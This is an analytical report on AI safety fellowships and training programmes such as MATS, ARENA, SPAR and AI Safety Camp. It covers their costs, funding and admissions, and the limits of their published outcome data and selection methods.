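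AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and work on it for four months. Fellows do not need a PhD or machine learning experience. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its fellows get a stipend, a mentor and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can work at Constellation, which also helps run the fellowship.

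A PhD takes much longer than any of these, which puts off people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. But it can give students years with one supervisor and a qualification that employers outside the field recognise. Charities have funded some students. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers its highest-ranked students up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). The Future of Life Institute has supported doctoral and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, but it is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the scheme (*Fellowships*).

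The table compares six of the programmes.

| Programme | Length | Pay or cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot technical course | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks, online | Free | Over 10,000 people across all BlueDot courses |
| ML4Good | 9 days, in person | Participants pay for travel, with some help available | About 20 people per camp |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, in person | ARENA pays for housing, food and travel | 35 offers to 571 applicants (6%) |
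| SPAR | 3 months at 5–20 hours a week, online | Unpaid | Over 500 places for 6,000 applicants (at least 8%) |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time | $15,000 plus housing and meals | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (6%) |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week for those starting in mid-2026 | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 |

Anthropic pays far more than the non-profits do. Its weekly stipend is about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026, though MATS also provided housing.

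### One applicant's path through MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The mentors work at AI companies, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Applications for MATS's summer 2026 program closed on 18 January. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and a second round of scoring narrowed the field. Those who remained applied to particular mentors, who set work tests or held interviews, then ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

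| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. The admission rate has fallen since then, but the standard may not have risen as much, because easier applications and growing public interest can attract many people who have little chance. But in the 2026 round, 63 people went on the waiting list after at least one mentor or team had ranked them. Some of them would probably have got in if there had been more mentors, or if each mentor could have taken another fellow.

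Applying to fellowships takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its writer spent 22 hours applying to an earlier MATS round and did not get an offer. The general application took four hours, applications to particular mentors 13, a coding test two and a work test three. Applicants can reuse some of this work elsewhere, since many fellowships ask similar questions.

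A successful applicant then spent June to August working on a research project with a mentor, either in Berkeley or London or remotely. A mentor's advice and contacts are hard to get otherwise. Besides the stipend, MATS provided $12,000 for computing, a research manager to help keep the project on course, and seminars with others in the field.

About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS will pay $7,680 a month for extensions after its winter 2027 cohort, and says more than 80% of extension applicants receive one. A fellow with a 12-month extension has almost 15 months in total, about 40% of the time that the doctoral students Waldinger studied typically spent on a thesis. Studies of long fellowships may therefore be more relevant to MATS than its advertised length suggests.

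When a fellowship ends, the fellow needs a job. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. They put the most weight on having worked with someone directly or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of qualifications, interviews and publications. A fellowship may therefore matter to these employers mainly as certification.

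Some employers suggested that programmes run four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Programmes would probably need to be longer to teach people well, so the best length depends on whether a field mainly wants to identify good researchers or train them.

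### Who pays

A few philanthropic funders provide most of the money for the non-profit programmes. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which probably provides well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. MATS also receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. BlueDot has raised $71 million since it began and has passed on $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

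In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. That is about ten times as much per year as the Sloan Foundation's first grants for theoretical neuroscience, or roughly five times after inflation. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, has since grown to 12 and wants 18 by the end of the year. Besides SPAR, it supports university groups and runs workshops and a residency for people who want to do non-research work. It also plans an incubator for new organisations and a database where programmes can share information about promising people who consent.

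One reader of the announcement warned that Kairos was spreading itself thin and might struggle to tell whether so many new projects were succeeding. This worry is reasonable given the speed of growth. Another risk is that so many programmes depend on the same funder. Alignment has fewer university posts and doctoral programmes to fall back on than theoretical neuroscience had by the time the Swartz fellowships closed.

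Full-time fellowships are expensive. Stipends and computing budgets for 120 fellows in summer 2026 would come to about $3.2 million, excluding housing, staff and extensions. Unpaid programmes such as SPAR shift much of the burden to participants, who have to find the time alongside a job or degree. AI companies fund their own fellowships, which also let them assess potential hires over a long period.

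### Does the field need more beginners?

Organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about as many as work in the whole field. The number of new researchers will be lower, since some people do more than one fellowship and others leave. Even so, the field would have to grow very quickly to employ most of them.

The people MATS interviewed said the main obstacle was a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need very little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had internal limits on hiring. MATS describes the results as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study. Because it runs a training programme for junior researchers, it has an interest in what employers say they need. But a shortage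 of supervisors is not an especially convenient finding for such a programme, which makes it somewhat more believable.

Other people think the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other work. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the largest gap was in generalists who can manage programmes, run organisations or start new ones. Only about seven fellowships prepared people for such work, with around 300 fellows expected in 2026. Organisers say a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the main requirements.

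Organisations can usually hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field. Experienced managers who also know the field well enough to judge its projects are harder to find, because applicants tend to have either the experience or the knowledge. An organisation without a head of operations may also be unable to hire researchers, because nobody has time to recruit and manage them.

Grantmakers are scarce as well. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, and they sometimes pass over good projects because they have no time to assess them. It is less clear what training would help. Some careers advisers think a grantmaker needs years of experience in the field, but some current grantmakers took the job straight after graduate school. Astra may already prepare a few people for this work, since 13 of the 34 mentors it lists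 for strategy and governance work at Coefficient Giving.

Experienced people from other professions could fill some of these gaps. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field should recruit them directly, because its main entry routes are fellowships designed for people starting their careers. Someone with a family and a senior job may be unable to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley on a trainee's stipend. Programmes have begun to respond to the wider shortage; MATS, for example, opened a track in autumn 2026 for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

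The strongest support for training more beginners comes from organisations that do it. BlueDot's *Startup studio* says the number of people working on AI safety needs to rise from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030. If there are about 2,500 people now, the field would have to grow 2.5-fold every year for four years:

2,500 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 98,000

Each person in the field would have to bring in an average of 1.5 newcomers a year. Employers say they cannot supervise the juniors they already have, so growth at this rate would need a different way of training people.

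Kairos makes a more modest case. It now estimates that the most promising people in its programmes take five to nine months to start contributing, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years for early-career people. The earlier estimate worried Kairos because very powerful AI might arrive before then. Kairos thinks the main reason for the change is a greater sense of urgency, with some people leaving university or well-paid jobs to enter the field. But the new estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants and the top 30% of those in its programme for university groups. Kairos also has many more applicants to choose from, so it may be admitting people who were already closer to being ready. The estimate is a reason to keep looking for exceptional beginners, but it is weak evidence of the value of training the average one.

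Another commenter on the Kairos grant asked whether training more safety researchers might help AI companies move faster, especially if the field lacks political work rather than researchers. Someone who runs a university group replied that, because so few people work on safety, gaining one safety researcher would be worth accidentally training one person who goes on to make AI more capable. Whether that is true depends on how much each of them achieves, and neither commenter offered evidence on this.

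Alignment research may lack good beginners as well as supervisors. Several fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite receiving many applications. Their organisers may have found too few suitable applicants, or may have missed some good ones among thousands of forms. There is better evidence that the field lacks supervisors than that it lacks beginners, but nearly all of it comes from interviews and the experience of a few organisations, not from counts of unfilled posts.

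### Will AI take over the work of junior researchers?

The employers in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. AI agents could already write whole features of a program, but senior engineers got more out of them because they notice when generated code is badly designed. A junior engineer may accept bad code and build on it until it all has to be rewritten. Employers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research programme. In the longer run, they expected to value research taste more, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

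AI has since become much better at part of this too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The experts and models chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. The experts had research experience related to their tasks, and many had recently worked at leading companies or universities. The organisers paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts was the standard for comparison.

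Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The leading models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have been about 0.3 times as efficient as the experts when MATS was finishing its interviews. Employers who expected research taste to remain a human advantage were therefore thinking about much weaker models.

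The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though they probably would at work, so the comparison does not show how well a person and a model would do together. The tasks also had results that the organisers could score, unlike many alignment questions, such as whether a method that works on today's models will still work on more capable ones.

Models have done less well at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs of proposals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than chance. The test also treats the researchers'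 preferences as correct, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing. But if employers share those researchers' views, a person who can pick the proposals they favour still has a useful skill.

Together, the two tests suggest that AI threatens the work of running a well-defined project sooner than the work of deciding which projects the field needs. Beginners usually do more of the first kind, but companies were still recruiting them in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were both looking for fellows that year, and both said they valued the ability to carry out research over formal qualifications. But a fellowship is a small commitment for a company, and does not show that it expects to employ as many junior researchers a few years from now.

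MATS now tests applicants for its empirical track on research taste as well as technical skill. In summer 2027 it will budget $24,000 per fellow for computing, twice as much as a year earlier, while raising the stipend by only 28%. Fellows with more computing power can run more experiments, so it should matter more that they choose good ones.

AI could also weaken mentors' reasons for taking on beginners. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes an exchange of guidance for beginners and project help for mentors. If an AI agent can run the experiments faster and needs less explanation, a busy mentor gains less from taking on a person. Some will still do it because they want to train their successors or find someone to hire. Others may need payment or more support, and Kairos plans to hire research managers to help SPAR's less experienced mentors. Without such help, fewer people could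 be willing to supervise in a field that is already short of supervisors and is getting more applicants.

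## What outcome data do alignment programmes have?

Alignment programmes publish a fair amount about where their former participants work, but very little about where those people would be working otherwise. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes checked what 17 of them had made public. They included MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, two printed caveats beside their main figure, and one gave the full cost of each outcome.

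Most of these programmes are young and small, and the people who run them seldom have any training in evaluation. But they could easily supply some of the missing details, such as how many alumni replied to a survey. They also have applications from the many people they turned away, and could use these to find a comparison group, as the US cancer prevention fellowship did.

The audit could only cover published results. According to MATS staff, Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail several times without releasing the findings. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, may know more than the public, but outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a round of about $13.1 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The funder found that applicants varied widely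 in how they tracked outcomes, and was considering a project to set clearer standards.

The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment of its nine-day camps that it had previously used only in a funding application. In it, ML4Good reports a response rate, tries to account for people who did not reply, and includes the full cost per outcome. It chose its measures before surveying its alumni, but not before running the camps. It has no comparison group yet but aims to add one for its next cohort. MATS said it was also working on a new analysis, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

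### MATS's surveys of its alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work (49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers).

Independent research can be a good position for someone with a grant and a clear plan, or a stopgap for someone who cannot find a job. One respondent had been applying for posts for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Counting the two groups together makes the job market for former fellows look better than it was.

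The 78% is also uncertain as an estimate for all alumni. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. About 56 of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work, which gives these limits:

if no non-respondent was doing alignment work: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

if every non-respondent was: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

The true share was probably somewhere between 36% and 78%, since people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

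MATS also reports that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Some of these posts are substantial, but the 68% figure cannot be compared with counts of journal papers in studies of medical fellowships.

MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship, but it does not give separate figures for the two answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not exist and "probably" means a 75% chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 20 of every 100 publications if all of the 78% had answered "possibly", and about 59 if they had all answered "probably". The respondents may also have judged badly, as the prizewinning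 entrepreneurs in McKenzie's study did.

MATS staff say their main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, so a fellow who would have arrived eventually can still be a success. In the survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, but 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. People that keen on alignment research might well have found another way into the field, or they might have wanted a mentor enough to work unpaid, in which case the fellowship could still have made a large difference.

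Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that many rejected applicants are very capable and have no better option than MATS. He sees a junior researcher's realistic alternative as applying for a grant and moving to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. If he is right, rejected applicants should be doing noticeably worse than fellows a few years later, and MATS would have much to gain from publishing a comparison.

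The survey is more reliable where people only had to remember what happened. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections the survey asked about. Respondents valued their peers more than their mentors, with 82% saying that peers had provided a significant part of the value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. The least useful mentors tended to be short of time or new to mentoring.

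Some of the strongest claims come from people who started organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Another, who founded the research group Timaeus, thought a similar research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Founders know a good deal about how they met their colleagues and got their first funding, so their accounts deserve more weight than a general impression that a fellowship helped. However, there are only a few of these accounts, and MATS chose which ones to publish.

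A few respondents described harm. One felt less at home in the field afterwards and lost some interest in it. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Three alumni from these cohorts said they were working to make AI more capable, though two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were helping to train new models at Anthropic, and one of those two said the job also covered alignment.

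MATS ran a second survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but it does not give a response rate. Its tables cover the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was the fourth or later. About 68 of them (64%) reported a publication since the fellowship, and about 35 (33%) reported a paper at a leading conference. Only 33 to 40% of those in the two most recent groups had published anything, as one would expect so soon after a fellowship. MATS counted missing answers as "no", so the true rates among respondents may be a little higher.

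The employment figures contain an error. In the written summary, 50 to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but in the table the range is 83 to 100%. The table also lists most respondents at a "frontier lab", a company that builds the most advanced models. Its percentages amount to about 101 of the 106 respondents at safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to be in both categories. Someone on a company's safety team could reasonably be counted in both. However, it is hard to believe that all 18 people from the most recent cohort are at frontier labs, as the table shows, when so many fellows stay on for an extension or join non-profits.

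The summary and the table also differ on how MATS helped. According to the summary, respondents mostly credited contacts and credentials and mentioned skills less often, but in the table, better research or technical skills come first.

| How MATS helped | Respondents who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
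| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

The difference between 32 and 30 is too small to matter. But a résumé and a reference both certify someone to employers, and together they received 51 mentions, though some people presumably mentioned both. This is consistent with what employers told MATS, which is that they rely on recommendations from people they trust. The survey therefore suggests that certification is a large part of what fellows gain, but it does not show that they gain more from it than from learning.

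In a review of its selection process, MATS (2026) recommends treating the 2025 survey results as an upper bound because the survey was voluntary and attracted engaged and successful alumni. It is sensible to treat the share of people working in the field this way.

### Former fellows on LinkedIn

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles to follow 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Clay probably collected the profiles in summer 2025, judging by a reader's comment on the work that cites a total of 446 MATS alumni, a figure MATS was using in the winter of 2025–26. The 2026 audit instead dates the work to January 2024.

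About 80% of these people were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without a formal definition of the field. Clay describes it as a rough guide. Some of the people profiled were still on a fellowship, and would therefore count as working in the field.

The larger problem is that Clay could find only alumni who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to a half of the total. If none of the others worked in AI safety, the share of all alumni who do would be 27 to 40%. That estimate is too low, since some senior researchers may have removed a fellowship from their profile to avoid unwanted messages. But the true share is probably below 80%, because people who have moved to another career have less reason to list a fellowship.

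The data are better on how people move between programmes. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 did one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 did one after it, with some doing both. About 20% of ERA's fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS fellows, so ERA seems to serve partly as a step towards other programmes. Clay thought it inefficient for more than 10% of people to take a second fellowship after one meant to lead to a job. Some readers disagreed, arguing that six months of mentorship may suit some people better than three.

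Similar percentages appear in recruitment material. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its 446 alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded an organisation. It also reported more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, which anyone with a list of the papers could check. LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many people that is. It also says that half of its spring 2025 papers got into NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each cohort has 12 to 16 people in teams of three or four, so that may mean about two papers out of four. The Talos fellowship, which places people in policy jobs, gives counts in a donation appeal: 58 of 83 alumni, or 70%.

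ERA gives no placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has testimonials from 12 fellows and lists the names and employers of 27 of the more than 200 people the programme has supported. The list shows that some former fellows have good jobs in the field, but not what the other 170 or more are doing. In an earlier post about its alumni's careers, ERA said it was carrying out an impact evaluation and might publish it.

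### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for beginners, is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research tried to estimate how many participants became alignment researchers because of the camp. Arb's directors had attended the camp, and both they and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft, but the published report still includes figures unfavourable to the programme.

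Holton and Yagudin started with a survey, but only 24 people replied, about 10% of all participants. They therefore looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and worked through their publications:

1. They looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, leaving out the camp project and anything that followed from it. They found 21 (21%).
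2. They removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since such people were likely to publish anyway. This left eight (8%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The figure rests on eight people out of 101, so the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is about 4 to 15%.

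Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share falls to four of 249 (1.6%). Another eight said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

These results show that a programme's placement rate can be much higher than the estimated share of participants it added to the field. Of the respondents, 71% were working on AI safety or had a side project in it, a figure that a programme could have advertised. Holton and Yagudin's best estimate of the share who were doing so because of the camp is about a tenth as large.

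Even the 8% depends on judgement, because there was no comparison group. The assessment acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in alignment, so some of the eight might have started publishing without it. The camp may also have changed the direction of people with research experience in AI, but the second step excludes all of them. Holton, who did the research, had expected almost nobody's path to have changed and was surprised by how many clear examples there were.

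### What a new researcher costs

The assessment of AI Safety Camp is also the most detailed published estimate of cost. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)

The cheapest combination is $60,000 ÷ (100 × 10%) = $6,000, and the most expensive is $300,000 ÷ (100 × 5%) = $60,000. Holton and Yagudin consider $12,000 to $30,000 most likely. The calculation leaves out participants' unpaid time. A "new researcher" may also have published only one piece of work, and Holton and Yagudin could not assess its quality.

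For comparison, they found that Long-Term Future Fund grants to individuals learning the skills for alignment research averaged $53,000 per person per year. The camp costs less, but it reaches people at an earlier stage, and many of them will need such a grant later.

Holton later converted the estimate into years of research. At $30,000 each, $1 million would produce about 33 researchers. If each then did the equivalent of ten good years of research, the field would gain about 333 years of work. The ten years are an assumption. If AI took over most of this work after three years, the gain would be only about 100 years.

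Other programmes' costs per participant are easier to find than their costs per researcher. ML4Good spends about €30,000 on a camp for 20 people, or €1,500 each. A MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget came to $27,000 in summer 2026, before housing and staff. At that price, MATS would have to add 90 researchers for every 100 fellows to match even the higher of AI Safety Camp's middle estimates of cost per researcher. MATS might still be the better use of money if its fellows do much better research, or if the work they produce during the fellowship is valuable in itself. Neither MATS nor AI Safety Camp has published the data needed to tell.

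### What courses measure

ARENA surveys its participants before the first day and on the last day. All 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course answered both surveys. Their average rating of their own skills, out of 10, rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for testing language models and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. Their confidence in programming an agent that learns by DQN, a standard method, rose from 3.3 to 7.9. ARENA reported similar gains for the 29 people on the course that began in January 2026.

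These results are better evidence of learning than most of the surveys of short courses described earlier, because everyone replied and the surveys were only five weeks apart. Few people would become that much more confident about a technical task in five weeks without working on it. Self-ratings can still mislead, so ARENA asked people afterwards how accurate their first answers had been. After the summer course, most thought their answers had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high. ARENA could also give everyone a programming test at the end, since applicants already take one to get in.

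Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn it at all, rather than learning it faster.

The summer course also shows why placement figures need careful reading. Six of the 26 (23%) finished with a full-time job in AI safety due to start within four months, but ARENA's report states that all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were partway through applications, and two of those applications came about through being at ARENA's venue. Those two are better evidence that the course affected careers than the six confirmed jobs. After the January course, four people were being considered for jobs, and one credited ARENA for it.

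ARENA's satisfaction scores are high and vary for reasons unrelated to research. ARENA reports an average of 8.9 out of 10 for its autumn 2025 course, then 9.7 in January and 8.8 in summer, when heatwaves made it hard to sleep in the accommodation.

BlueDot Impact makes the largest claim of these programmes and explains it the least. Its website states that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course, but does not define an impactful role there or give the number of graduates counted. If the rate held for all of its more than 10,000 alumni, at least 2,500 people would have found such roles, about as many as work in the whole field. Either the definition is broad and includes many jobs outside AI safety, or the 25% applies to only some graduates. In an earlier job advert, BlueDot gave a slightly lower rate, with around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it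 had trained in high-impact jobs.

For an early alignment course that cost £440 per student, the team behind BlueDot used application forms and LinkedIn profiles to compare how many people worked on AI safety before the course and some time later. Only 18 of the 342 people they admitted (5%) already did so at the start. This baseline keeps a programme from taking credit for people who already had jobs in the field, but it does not show how many of the others would have found one anyway.

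### How much the figures establish

The table sets the main results side by side. The last row, on the cancer prevention fellowship, shows what a comparison group adds.

| Programme | Measure | People counted | Response rate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% doing alignment work | 72 | 46% | None |
| MATS, 2025 | 64% had published since the fellowship | 106 | Not given | None |
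| Nine fellowships | About 80% working in AI safety | 647 | No survey; profiles cover a third to a half of alumni | None |
| AI Safety Camp | 8% plausibly changed career because of it | 101 | No survey; public records | None |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Self-rated skill in testing models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 | 26 | 100% | None |
| Talos | 70% placed | 83 | Not given | None |
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given | None |
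| BlueDot | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not given | Not given | None |
| Cancer prevention fellowship, 2014 | 52% of fellows worked mainly in the field | 119 | 59% | 85 rejected finalists, of whom 15% did |

The data show that fellowships have become a main route into the field. About 520 of Clay's 647 people (80 per cent) were in the field, which has perhaps two to three thousand people in total. That is roughly one person in five, and the real share could be higher because the profiles cover at most half of the alumni. A few were still fellows, and the two counts may define the field differently, but neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion.

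ARENA participants leave more confident in specific technical skills, most MATS respondents met someone they could work with, and former fellows have founded several of the field's organisations. The best available estimate of effects on careers is the 5 to 10% for AI Safety Camp. This estimate cannot be applied directly to full-time fellowships, which give people far more time and better access to employers, but also select people who are more likely to succeed without them.

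None of the 17 programmes had reported on displacement, meaning whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. The auditor found related data from only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and sometimes recommends candidates to employers. It noted 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it was not otherwise considering. Even in those cases, the employer might have found another good candidate.

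## Can alignment programmes tell in advance who will do well?

Alignment fellowships reject most of their applicants, so their results depend partly on how well they choose. If application scores are poor predictors of who will do good research, fellowships are turning away many people who would have done as well as those they admit. But poor predictions would also make the fellowships easier to evaluate, because applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much like those who narrowly got one.

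Even a score that predicts performance fairly well is a poor guide to choosing between applicants near the admission cutoff. The table shows how often the higher-scoring of two applicants would do better research, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Gap between the two scores | If scores and performance have a correlation of 0.3 | If the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
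| 0.1 standard deviations | 51% | 52% |
| 1 standard deviation | 59% | 66% |
| 2 standard deviations | 67% | 79% |

A programme with such a score can reasonably reject people far below the cutoff, but its choice between two people close to the cutoff will be little better than chance. Those just below the cutoff are a fair comparison group only if the score alone decides who gets in, and mentors often use interviews and work tests as well.

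### What predicted success at MATS

The best data on this come from an analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of applications to five MATS cohorts. It has no named author, but the writer probably worked at or for MATS, because they had access to private application records and call MATS's application score "our composite".

In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants took a timed coding test made by CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with who got in, and with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. It measures the relationship between scores and admission by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

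| Cohort | AUC for admission (95% confidence interval) | Applicants | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 499 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 894 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 924 | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicted admission reasonably well, probably in part because reviewers could see the scores. But fellows with higher scores did not get better ratings. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between scores and ratings was about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05.

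Other parts of the application did somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, technical background and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. These percentages come from the paper's table, which contradicts the figure of less than 25% in its text. The true figures are probably lower, because the analysis used at least seven predictors for the later cohorts, which had only 67 and 55 fellows with complete data. In groups that small, seven random predictors would typically account for 11 to 13% of the variation.

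The ratings are also an imperfect measure of research ability. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one overall factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these scores, when no single factor could account for much more than 25% if the four qualities were unrelated. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's good general impression of a fellow raises every score. Good researchers may also be good at several things, and the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

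Mentors also differ in how strictly they rate people, and most of them chose the fellows they were rating. Inconsistent ratings make any predictor look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between fellows. If it is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.28. Unreliable ratings may therefore explain why the application predicted ratings only modestly, but they would not erase a strong relationship between coding scores and ratings.

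### Why a useful test can look useless

A test can predict performance well among applicants but not at all among the people a programme admits. Statisticians call this restriction of range. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) gives the example of age and athletic performance. Most college students can outrun both toddlers and people in their eighties, but a study of college students alone would find little connection between age and performance, because the students are all about the same age.

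Selection can also hide a relationship because people who do badly on one criterion need to do well on another to get in. Suppose 16 people apply to a fellowship. Each has a coding score from 1 to 4 and a judgement score from 1 to 4, and every combination occurs once. Their research performance is the sum of the two scores. The fellowship gives coding too much weight and admits everyone for whom

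2 × coding + judgement ≥ 9

Six people get in.

| Coding score | Average performance of all applicants | People admitted | Average performance of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0 | – |

Among all applicants, each extra point in coding goes with an extra point of performance. Among the six admitted, coding scores seem to make no difference, because the two people with a coding score of 3 got in only by having good judgement. Small found the same pattern in computer simulations that admitted 23% of applicants. When the simulated committee gave a test twice the weight it deserved, test scores did not correlate significantly with performance among admitted students, and correlated negatively among the weaker half.

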